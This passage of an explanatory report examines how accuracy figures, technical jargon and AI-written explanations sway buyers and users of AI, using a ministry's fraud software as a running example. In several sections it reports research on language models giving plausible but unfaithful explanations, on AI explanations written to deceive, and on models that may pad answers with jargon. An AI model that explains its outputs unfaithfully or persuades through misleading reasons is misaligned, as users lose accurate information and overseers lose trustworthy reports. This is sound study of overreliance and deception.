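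A model can also score highly and still leave users unhappy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and reports that most feedback was negative. This is one commentator's reading of online reactions, which may not represent customers in general. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with. Few of the benchmarks in a launch announcement would show a buyer this problem.

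### Why 99% accuracy can be worthless

Suppliers of software that predicts or detects events often quote its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. This figure can be misleading when the event is rare. Suppose a port wants warning of a dangerous equipment failure that happens on one day in 100. A program that always predicts "no failure" would be 99% accurate but would miss every failure.

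Now suppose a supplier offers a real warning tool. Its sensitivity, the share of failure days on which it raises an alarm, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of normal days on which it stays silent, is 95%. Over 10,000 days it would give these results:

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

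The tool is right on 90 + 9,405 = 9,495 days, so it is about 95% accurate. But only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it tells staff how often an alarm they respond to will be real. False alarms outnumber real ones because normal days are so common that false alarms on just 5% of them add up to 495.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event happens. If the supplier tested the same tool on records in which half the days had a failure, about 95% of its alarms would be real. The supplier could truthfully present that figure, even though only about 15% of the alarms at the port would be real.

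The tool may still be worth buying. It is less accurate than the program that always predicts "no failure", but it catches 90 out of 100 failures, while that program catches none. The chance of a failure is 15% when there is an alarm, compared with 1% overall and about 0.1% when there is no alarm. The port would have to investigate six or seven alarms for each failure it caught. That is worthwhile if an inspection takes ten minutes and a failure could kill someone, but not if every alarm closes the port for a day. For the ministry's fraud software, each false alarm would mean investigating an honest claimant.

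### How people read these figures

Medical training doesn't reliably protect people from this mistake. In a 1978 study, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely a person who tested positive for a disease was to have it. The disease affected one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people. Eleven of the 60 gave the correct answer, about 2%. Almost half said 95%, apparently confusing the share of healthy people the test clears with the share of positive results that are correct.

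Presenting the same facts as counts, such as "90 of 585 alarms", helps. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of many experiments and found that about 4% of participants solved such problems when they saw percentages, compared with 24% when they saw counts. Even with counts, about three-quarters still got the wrong answer, so a board would do better to ask for the number of false alarms than to work it out in a meeting.

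Accuracy figures also affect how far people follow a system. Yin and colleagues (2019) had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model, and gave different groups different figures for its accuracy. Participants trusted the model more when the stated accuracy was higher, but the accuracy they then observed also mattered, and could change how much the stated figure counted. Relying on a stated figure is reasonable if it is honestly reported, but it can mislead a buyer when the figure comes from data other than the buyer's own, because an approval board usually votes before it can observe the system's accuracy. Like most laboratory studies, these experiments tested reliance on single predictions, not purchases.

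### A hallucination rate for hospitals

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the software makes up. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

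A hospital would need to know what counts as severe. Suppose one summary in 1,000 contains an invented detail and reviewers class one in 100 of those details as severe. The severe error rate is then 1 in 100,000, although staff encounter invented details 100 times as often. The hospital would also need to know how the company looked for errors, because a count of only those that busy clinicians report will be too low. If a check of n summaries finds no severe errors, the 95% upper limit on the severe error rate is about 3/n. Reviewers would therefore have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000. At two minutes per summary, that would take 10,000 hours.

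Pieces paid no fine. It agreed to disclose what such figures meant and how it had calculated them if it advertised them in future. The company denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's announcement misrepresented the agreement, which contained no finding that the product was unsafe. No court ruled on the dispute, so the case doesn't establish how often the software invented something.

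## Does technical detail make a weak explanation more convincing?

Besides quoting figures, suppliers usually explain how their product works, often in terms that the board can't check. Some technical detail is useful. For example, the ministry needs to know if the supplier trained the fraud software on claims from before a change in the benefit rules. Other technical detail is superfluous, meaning it adds nothing to the logic of an explanation. Most of what psychologists know about the influence of superfluous detail comes from experiments that added brain science to explanations of human behaviour.

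### Explanations with a brain scan added

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and four colleagues published three experiments in which people rated explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation attributed this to people's trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad explanation only restated the finding: "subjects make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others".

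Each explanation also came in a version with irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints a slightly edited text, which starts, "Brain scans indicate that this 'curse' happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry". This names a location in the brain but doesn't explain why knowing a fact would distort anyone's guess about other people, so it doesn't improve the circular explanation.

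The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the circular ones. The neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the circular explanations, a boost psychologists call the seductive allure effect. It did not raise the experts' ratings of them, and the experts found the good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it. The students' results suggest that taking a course in the subject doesn't protect people from the effect.

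### How large the boost is

Other researchers have found the effect many times, though it is modest. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports five repeats of the test of circular explanations, with nearly 800 people. In these results and the original data combined, neuroscience raised satisfaction with the explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, from about 4.2 to 4.6.

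A later meta-analysis, which Väth and colleagues cite as confirmation of the effect, pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications. Among people without expertise, adding neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who reads an explanation with neuroscience will give a higher rating than someone who reads one without it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if neuroscience had no effect. Results varied so much that a new experiment might plausibly find a large boost or a slight reversal. The true average may also be lower, because small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Only one of the four unpublished studies the analysts knew of found a significant effect.

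In the original experiments, the explanations with neuroscience were also longer, which could account for part of their higher ratings. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the two effects by writing long and short versions of the explanations, both with and without neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to +3, neuroscience raised the average rating by 0.23 points and extra length raised it by 0.22, independently of each other. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than circular ones. Adding both neuroscience and length to a circular explanation can therefore make up about 0.45 points, or nearly two-thirds of that gap.

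Pictures of brains seem to make an explanation only slightly more convincing. A well-known 2008 experiment found that people agreed more with a news article about lie detection when a brain image appeared beside it. Michael and colleagues tried to build on this result but could not reproduce it reliably, and ended up running ten experiments with 1,971 people. Combining these with the original data, they estimated that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, about a quarter of the original estimate. The article already described brain research, so its words may have swayed readers before they looked at the picture.

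A broader version of the finding is that people prefer explanations that borrow terms from a more fundamental science. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, describe their earlier experiment covering six fields. Participants gave higher ratings to explanations of biology that included irrelevant chemistry, for example, and to explanations of psychology that included irrelevant neuroscience. If this "reductive allure" is real, computing terms are more likely to have a similar effect in explanations of AI.

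The evidence for the reductive allure is weaker, however. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment in a student project. The irrelevant language had no significant effect (p = 0.376). But the students also found no significant preference for good explanations over bad ones (p = 0.062), which had been a particularly strong result in the original. A test that misses such a strong effect could easily miss a weaker one, so this result is little help in judging whether the reductive allure exists.

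### Being satisfied and being convinced

A board may approve a tool without finding the explanation of it satisfying. In the meta-analysis, adding neuroscience to an explanation raised people's satisfaction with it, their rating of its quality and their sense of having understood it by 0.28 standard deviations, but raised their agreement with its conclusion by only 0.09. The difference is large, but the analysts noticed it after looking at the data, so it needs a planned test.

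Suppose 100 boards hear a plain explanation of a tool and 30 approve it. Their opinions of the tool follow a bell curve, and each board approves if its opinion is above a fixed threshold. If superfluous detail shifted those opinions as much as it shifts satisfaction, 40 boards would approve. If it shifted them only as much as it shifts agreement, 33 would. Anyone who used satisfaction ratings to predict approvals could overestimate the number of extra approvals by a factor of about three.

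An experiment by Rhodes and colleagues found that including neuroscience in a news article about psychological research greatly increased readers' sense that they understood it, by 0.94 standard deviations. It did not make the same readers more convinced or better at spotting a flaw in the research. Board members who wrongly believe they understand a system may not ask the questions that would reveal its problems, even if the explanation doesn't persuade them to vote for it.

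Mock trials come closer to real decisions, but their results conflict. Brain images alone usually don't change verdicts, while other neuroscientific evidence has sometimes made jurors much less likely to recommend a death sentence. A brain abnormality can make a defendant seem less blameworthy, which favours a lighter sentence, but also more likely to reoffend, which favours a harsher one. Technical language about fraud software has no obvious equivalent to this double effect, so the trials are a poor guide to how it influences purchases.

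The boost also depends on whether people compare explanations. In one experiment, adding a brain image improved ratings by half a standard deviation when people had already seen a version without it, but had no effect when they saw the version with the image first. Weisberg and colleagues asked 255 people to choose between a good explanation and a bad one. People generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. A board comparing two bids is in a similar position. It could reject a working product explained in plain words and buy a faulty one whose supplier used technical terms to cover a gap.

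### How much expertise protects people

Väth and colleagues began with a classroom exercise in Göttingen, in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation between 2008 and 2022. Adding neuroscience hardly changed the ratings of the circular explanation and lowered those of the good one by about half a point. The results varied a lot from year to year, and the overall pattern stabilized only after about 400 students had taken part.

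The researchers then ran an online experiment with all 18 of the original findings. Its 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. The fitted model's coefficients imply that the boost disappears at a level of expertise slightly above a degree in the natural sciences. Experts rated circular explanations lower when they contained neuroscience. Unlike the 2008 study, this one found no evidence that neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones.

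Experts were not noticeably better than other participants at telling good explanations from circular ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3, and some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. Ratings also varied about as much with the psychological finding being explained as with whether the explanation was good or circular. People might therefore rate a supplier's explanation highly simply because of its subject.

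Expertise seems to protect people only in their own field. Scientists from other disciplines still show the effect, but added neuroscience did not sway experts in personnel selection who were evaluating a personality test. Those experts knew that kind of product well, whereas a board buying AI does not. Its finance director may spot padded accounts but still be impressed by irrelevant technical detail in a description of a neural network.

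This research has included few officials. After one study of articles about education, the researchers wanted to find out whether the effect also holds for teachers, administrators and policy makers, according to the British Psychological Society. The Society also pointed out that the articles with extra neuroscience were longer and had more elaborate images, which may be why readers found them more credible.

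### Why jargon helps a bad explanation

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, the psychologists Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to find out why technical terms have this effect. Earlier findings seemed contradictory, with jargon making explanations more satisfying in some studies and harder to understand in others. They suspected that the result depends on how complete the explanation is.

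One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular answer was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A version of the same length replaced the plain words with jargon: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Another version added jargon to the plain words. A complete answer described how crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy absorbs and gives off again as light. A partial answer gave only some of these steps. Separate groups of more than 700 people rated the circular, partial and complete answers from 1 to 7.

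| Explanation | Plain words | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Partial | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Complete | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying. Adding it to partial or complete explanations made no reliable difference to their satisfaction ratings, and replacing plain words with it lowered them. Jargon also generally made explanations harder to understand. Circular explanations with jargon still scored well below complete ones in plain words, but the gap between complete and circular explanations fell from 1.6 points when both used plain words to 0.8 when both used jargon. Someone who judges a supplier's explanation by how satisfying it feels will therefore find it harder to tell whether a jargon-filled one explains anything.

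Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and then assume that the jargon fills it. For example, a reader who doesn't know what a charged lepton is would assume that colliding leptons are the missing reason for the light. If people do this, jargon should make a circular explanation seem to have fewer gaps, and it did. Readers who saw fewer gaps also tended to be more satisfied with the explanation.

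Jargon made the writer look like an expert in both complete and circular explanations, but it raised satisfaction only with the circular ones, so apparent expertise can't be the whole reason. Readers weren't learning anything from the terms either, because invented ones, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", also raised satisfaction in two experiments. One of the two presented the explanations as social media posts and showed each person only one version, so the effect doesn't depend on comparing versions.

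The evidence that gaps are the cause is partly circumstantial. The same people rated both the gaps and their own satisfaction, so someone who liked an explanation for another reason may have reported fewer gaps in it. Experiments that drew people's attention to the gaps provide more direct evidence.

Being reassured by jargon can be reasonable. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that a reader may take a technical term as a sign that somebody else understands the matter, which is often true. In several of their experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. This would be useful for a board with an independent expert to ask, but the most readily available expert in a sales meeting usually works for the supplier.

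### Trying to explain it yourself

If jargon satisfies people because they assume it fills a gap in an explanation, they should be less satisfied after having to look for what fills that gap. Cruz and Lombrozo had 512 people read and rate two circular explanations, one with jargon and one without. The participants then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon and rated the originals again. Satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points, from about 3.9 to 3.5, while satisfaction with the plain version rose slightly, from about 2.8 to 3.0. The advantage of jargon shrank by about half, from 1.1 points to 0.5.

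In another experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that they would have needed a complete explanation to answer. This remedy was weaker, lowering satisfaction with the jargon version of a circular explanation by about 0.2 points. Ratings of complete explanations fell by only 0.13 points on average, so asking such questions seems unlikely to turn people against a sound explanation.

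Writing an explanation also removed most of the extra confidence that people who had read jargon had in their own understanding. Before writing, they expected considerably higher ratings from others than people who had read plain words expected. In an analysis of 374 participants who had made a serious attempt, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any jargon.

The researchers then showed these explanations to 421 new people. Explanations that had kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those written by people who had read plain versions, but explanations that had lost it did not score reliably higher. People who can reproduce technical terms may also be better writers, so the jargon may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that an official who copies a supplier's jargon into a briefing note may impress a minister who never met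 the supplier.

The researchers expected people who had read jargon to overestimate how well others would rate their explanations, but participants in every group underestimated their ratings. Jargon did make participants' predictions less informative. Among people who dropped the jargon, expected and actual ratings were essentially unrelated before they wrote their explanations (a correlation of 0.06) and very weakly related afterwards (0.16).

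A board could use the same exercise with little effort. After the presentation, each member would write two or three sentences on why the software flags one claim and not another, without using any term they could not define. Members who got stuck would know what to ask the supplier. However, the exercise can only reveal that an explanation is missing. A supplier might clearly and completely explain software that performs badly, and members could then repeat that explanation.

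### From brain scans to AI

Suppose the ministry asks why the fraud software flags certain claims. "It flags claims that look suspicious" is circular, and most members would notice. "It flags claims with anomalous latent embeddings" sounds better, but an embedding is just a list of numbers that a model uses to represent something, so this answer means only that the software classed the claim as unusual. "It flags claims where the rent is far above that of similar homes nearby" gives a reason that a clerk could check. If the gap-filling account applies to AI, we would expect people to rate the answer about embeddings more highly than it deserves.

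Numbers can impress people in a similar way. Weisberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which bogus mathematics improved people's ratings of research abstracts. Ehsan and colleagues tested numbers as explanations of an AI system's behaviour, in a study where participants watched virtual robots carry out tasks (VentureBeat, *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds*, 2021). People with and without training in AI trusted bare numbers from a robot even though they could not use them to work out what it was doing. The researchers called this unwarranted faith in numbers.

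This is compatible with the brain research, in which expertise protected people, because the brain scans still impressed the 22 neuroscience students, who had some training. Training may also teach people that numbers like these usually mean something without teaching them to interpret the particular numbers they see. People can also misinterpret a familiar figure. VentureBeat mentions other research in which business analysts wrongly took an AI system's accuracy score as a measure of its overall performance.

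*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) comes closest to the question an approval board faces. It describes a crowdsourced experiment in which explanations of a predictive model included accurate but superfluous or irrelevant data. The extra data led people to trust the model and think well of it in other ways without good reason, even when it was plainly discriminatory.

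This goes further than the neuroscience experiments. The curse of knowledge is a real finding, so a reader who likes a circular explanation of it still believes something true. People who come to trust a discriminatory model have misjudged the model itself, and a board that did the same might approve it. Checking the supplier's facts would not prevent this mistake, because the data added in the study were accurate. The board would have to ask whether each fact bears on how the model treats people. For instance, the number of training records doesn't show whether the software flags honest claimants from one neighbourhood more often than those from another.

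The result also complicates the finding about brain images, which had almost no effect across the ten experiments. Cruz and Lombrozo suspect that graphics and formulas people can't interpret may work like jargon. Unlike a brain scan, a chart of a model's data appears to contain evidence about the thing people are judging. If that is why such charts persuade people, a decorative picture of a neural network should do little to make a supplier's claims more convincing, while a chart of irrelevant statistics could do a lot.

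These experiments support the claim that irrelevant technical content can improve people's opinion of an AI system, but they are weaker evidence that people use it to fill gaps in an explanation. Faith in numbers could instead come from a belief that anything numerical is objective. If so, numbers would make complete explanations more convincing as well as circular ones. An experiment could test which account is right by giving people circular and complete explanations of the same AI system, with and without jargon. Having participants approve or reject the system would also test whether the small effect on agreement in the neuroscience research holds for AI.

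Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that language models could learn from their training data that people respond well to technical terms, and so add superfluous jargon by default. They regard this as a form of misalignment, because the reader wants to understand something and the model gives an explanation that merely feels satisfying. Their experiments did not test this prediction. An official who asks a chatbot to explain a supplier's proposal can guard against the problem by asking for a version without technical terms and checking whether it still gives a reason.

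## Do AI explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

The fraud software in the ministry's demonstration gave a paragraph of reasons for each flag. Suppliers often present such explanations as a safeguard because they expect a clerk who reads weak reasons to reject the flag. This safeguard works only if wrong flags come with visibly weak reasons, or if clerks check the reasons they read.

### How researchers test an explanation

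To test the effect of an explanation, researchers give one group an AI's advice alone and another group the same advice with an explanation. Participants usually give their own answer before seeing the advice. Researchers count how often people accept right advice and wrong advice separately, because an explanation that made people agree with everything would look like a success in a study where the AI was nearly always right.

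Advice strongly influences people even without an explanation. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 Americans to rate health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated fact-checker, which was wrong half the time, then gave a verdict alone, with a poor explanation that might mention cats when the statement was about humans, or with a plausible explanation from ChatGPT. More than half of people moved their ratings towards the verdict even when it came alone. The type of feedback also mattered, but often less than whether people got any advice at all.

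### Plausible reasons and real ones

Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is whether it describes what produced the system's output, plausibility is whether it makes sense to the reader, and utility is whether it helps someone reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision.

A language model can produce a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, because nothing forces the explanation to match the computation behind the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, but their explanations discussed the content of the question and did not mention the pattern.

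The same thing could happen with benefit claims. Suppose the fraud software flags a claim mainly because of the claimant's postcode, and a language model attached to it writes that the rent is unusually high. A clerk checks the rent, finds that it is high, and accepts the flag. The explanation was true, but the ministry still doesn't know that its software selects people by where they live, which a faithful explanation would have revealed.

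How much it matters whether an explanation shows what the model used depends on the decision. Someone who only wants to know whether one answer is right can use any true and relevant evidence, even if the model never used it. But a board that has to predict how the software will treat next year's claims needs to know what makes the software flag a claim.

### Right and wrong answers get a similar boost

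*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of explanation that chatbots give by default. In the study, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

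The researchers created the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph for each. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. For responses without sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.5 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones.

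| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The explanation increased overreliance, with people agreeing with wrong answers about five percentage points more often. They also agreed with right answers 11 points more often, so their overall accuracy rose slightly. When sources were already present, adding an explanation raised agreement by 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones, and overall accuracy fell by about a point. The overall accuracy figures are simple averages of the results for right and wrong answers, and changes this small could be due to chance.

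Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who saw a wrong answer without sources, 65% wrote a follow-up question when the answer had no explanation and 28% did when it had one. A board that hears a fluent reason for each flag may move on to the next item without asking about it.

The levels of agreement in the table would probably differ for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. This is why participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones when neither came with an explanation. Participants also didn't answer alone first, so some of those who agreed with Theta would have given the same answer anyway. The comparison between responses with and without an explanation is still fair, because the researchers assigned the responses at random.

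### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources had a more useful effect than explanations. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by ten points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong but gave sources, participants who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may be because more careful people chose to click.

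The links in this experiment were real and mostly led to accurate information. Fake or inaccurate ones might have done harm, because the presence of links was enough to impress people. Participants described answers with links as more credible, and their confidence rose even when Theta was wrong. A supplier could benefit in the same way by listing references, even if nobody on the board opens them.

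People also noticed some contradictions, which appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

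That is an improvement, but most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Contradictions are also unreliable warnings. If a stronger model contradicts itself less often, its users get fewer warnings about the mistakes it still makes.

### Explanations written to mislead

ChatGPT argued for wrong answers in that experiment because the researchers asked it to, and someone with worse motives could ask it to do the same. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when an AI system misleads people about the news. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 headlines from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI verdict on each one, and could then revise the rating. About half the verdicts were deceptive. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also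 saw reasons for them.

Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than bare wrong verdicts did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Part of that difference may be due to people's prior beliefs. If someone already thinks a true headline is probably true, an honest explanation can raise their belief only a little, while a deceptive one can lower it a lot.

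People were less convinced when the reasons did not support the verdict. As evidence for a headline about a television network's expansion plans, one explanation stated that the network backed Donald Trump and had hired a former Trump campaign manager. Both statements could be true without the network planning to expand. A reader can notice such a gap without knowing the subject, whereas spotting a false claim usually requires knowing or looking up the truth.

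An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also included 610 people who rated trivia. Neither a tendency to reflect before answering nor distrust of AI reliably protected participants. The trivia results need some caution because one printed example treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. The 2025 paper covers only the headlines.

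A third experiment, reported in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), kept the AI's answers fixed and varied how the explanations presented them. The 205 participants reported nearly the same trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers as in ordinary explanations of right ones. The effect was strongest among people who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI strongly. It was also stronger on harder tasks, and stronger in fact-based subjects such as medicine and business than in mathematics or law. Participants who repeatedly noticed misleading explanations gradually lost trust, but a run of sound ones restored it.

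The study measured ratings of trust, and trust only partly determines what people do. It still points to a gap in how organisations test AI, because someone who can edit the explanations can influence users without changing the model. An accuracy test would not detect this.

### Screening new ideas

Few experiments resemble an approval decision as closely as one that Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran with MIT Solve, a programme that selects and supports projects with a social purpose. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* reports that 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 early-stage ideas, which were real submissions to a 2024 competition on health equity. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

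One group of evaluators worked without AI, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each idea, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Those who saw rationales followed the recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better.

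The researchers judged decisions against the views of an expert panel. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version of the research, in which the rationales led evaluators to follow advice to reject ideas that the panel would have advanced. The rationales also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation. The 2025 abstract reports that both AI groups outperformed the group without AI, but the later version credits only the bare recommendations with improving decisions.

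Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the later version, reports that rationales reduced wrongful approvals but increased wrongful rejections. Rationales did not make people agree more across the board, as agreement was roughly 75% in both AI groups. A funder with little money to waste might accept that trade-off between errors, but a programme looking for unusual ideas probably wouldn't. Lane and colleagues warn that rationales may increase the rejection of promising unconventional ideas.

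Evaluators may be easier to persuade to reject an idea than to pass it because rejection commits nobody to anything. An evaluator who passes a weak idea may have to defend the choice later, while one given a written case for rejection already has a defence. The researchers also point to people's tendency to give more weight to negative information than to positive.

The experiment is limited as evidence about approval boards for two reasons. The panel's opinion is only a stand-in for the truth, since nobody knows which rejected ideas would have succeeded. And the AI gave advice about health projects, whereas a board buying AI has to judge the AI itself. But a ministry that used a chatbot to screen suppliers' bids would be in nearly the same position as the evaluators. In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve describes guarding against wrongly failed applications and concludes that it is not ready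 to use AI rationales in feedback to applicants.

### How accurate the AI must be for an explanation to help

An explanation that increases overreliance can still improve decisions on average, as the table from Kim and colleagues suggests. Whether it does depends on how often the AI is right. In an invented case, an explanation raises people's acceptance of right advice by 10 percentage points and their acceptance of wrong advice by 15. If the AI is right on a share *a* of cases, the change in correct decisions per 100 cases is

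10a − 15(1 − a) = 25a − 15

The explanation helps only if the AI is right more than 60% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it produces 9 extra correct decisions and 1.5 extra mistakes per 100 cases, a net gain of 7.5 correct decisions. At 50% accuracy, it produces 5 extra correct decisions and 7.5 extra mistakes, a net loss of 2.5.

The calculation assumes a choice between two options, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. It also assumes that the explanation has the same effect on acceptance however accurate the AI is, and that accepting wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting right advice. If accepting wrong advice did four times as much harm, the threshold would be 60/(10 + 60), or about 86%.

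The same method gives a threshold for the explanations Kim and colleagues tested. Explanations without sources raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6, so they would help if the AI was right more than about 29% of the time. For explanations with sources, the threshold would be about 57%. Most current systems' accuracy on ordinary factual questions is well above both thresholds, so their explanations may well do more good than harm on average.

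However, the relevant accuracy is the share of right answers among the advice people review. The port's warning tool was right on 95% of days, but only 15% of its alarms were real. If the fraud software did the same, 15 out of every 100 flags would be right, and an explanation with the invented effects would lead clerks to pursue one or two more frauds and about 13 more honest claimants.

The average can also hide a problem for a ministry that employs clerks to catch the software's mistakes. In the example with 90% accuracy, clerks who see the explanation make better decisions overall but miss 15 more of every 100 mistakes the software makes. If the board approved the software because a person would check each flag, that check is weaker than the board thought.

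### When checking is cheaper than trusting

Explanations can also reduce overreliance. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people who accept wrong advice are often making a reasonable choice about effort. A person with AI advice can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the advice, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes almost no effort, so checking is worthwhile only if the expected benefit of catching a mistake exceeds the effort. People should therefore check more when an explanation is easy to verify or when more is at stake.

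The researchers tested this account with 731 people in five studies, in which a simulated AI helped participants find the exit of a maze. When a maze was hard to solve, an explanation that showed the route reduced overreliance, because following the route is easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were hard to follow reduced it less. Participants also overrelied less when they could earn more money for a correct answer.

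This would explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes one in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. To check the work, participants could read the passage or study the summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, so they accepted the AI's decision.

A ministry clerk can check the explanation "the rent on the form differs from the rent on page 3 of the lease" in half a minute. To check "this claim resembles earlier frauds", the clerk would have to investigate the whole file, which the ministry bought the software to avoid. The account may also explain why rationales failed in the idea-screening experiment, since nobody can quickly check whether a new health project will work. Board members watching a demo can't check the reasons at all, because they don't have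 the claim files.

Expertise makes some AI answers easier to check. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to AI assistance even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) covers research on the same task with doctors and lay people, and reports that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

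Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that participants undervalued explanations even when these added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. In another experiment, participants acted as lenders who used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who were not White, participants were more likely to override its recommendations, as supporters of explainable AI hope. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know about any such bias. An official with a savings target could be tempted to do the same.

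The evidence on whether AI explanations lead people to accept wrong answers is unsettled. In 2026 Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues reported that people recovered from 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself, compared with 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. They called this a "persuasion paradox". According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they revised the paper in August and dropped the phrase. The difference in error recovery across their four types of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and they now conclude that no single type works for every task. This result is too weak to show that explanations more than halve people's chances of catching a mistake, but it doesn't show that explanations are harmless.

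### Answering before the AI does

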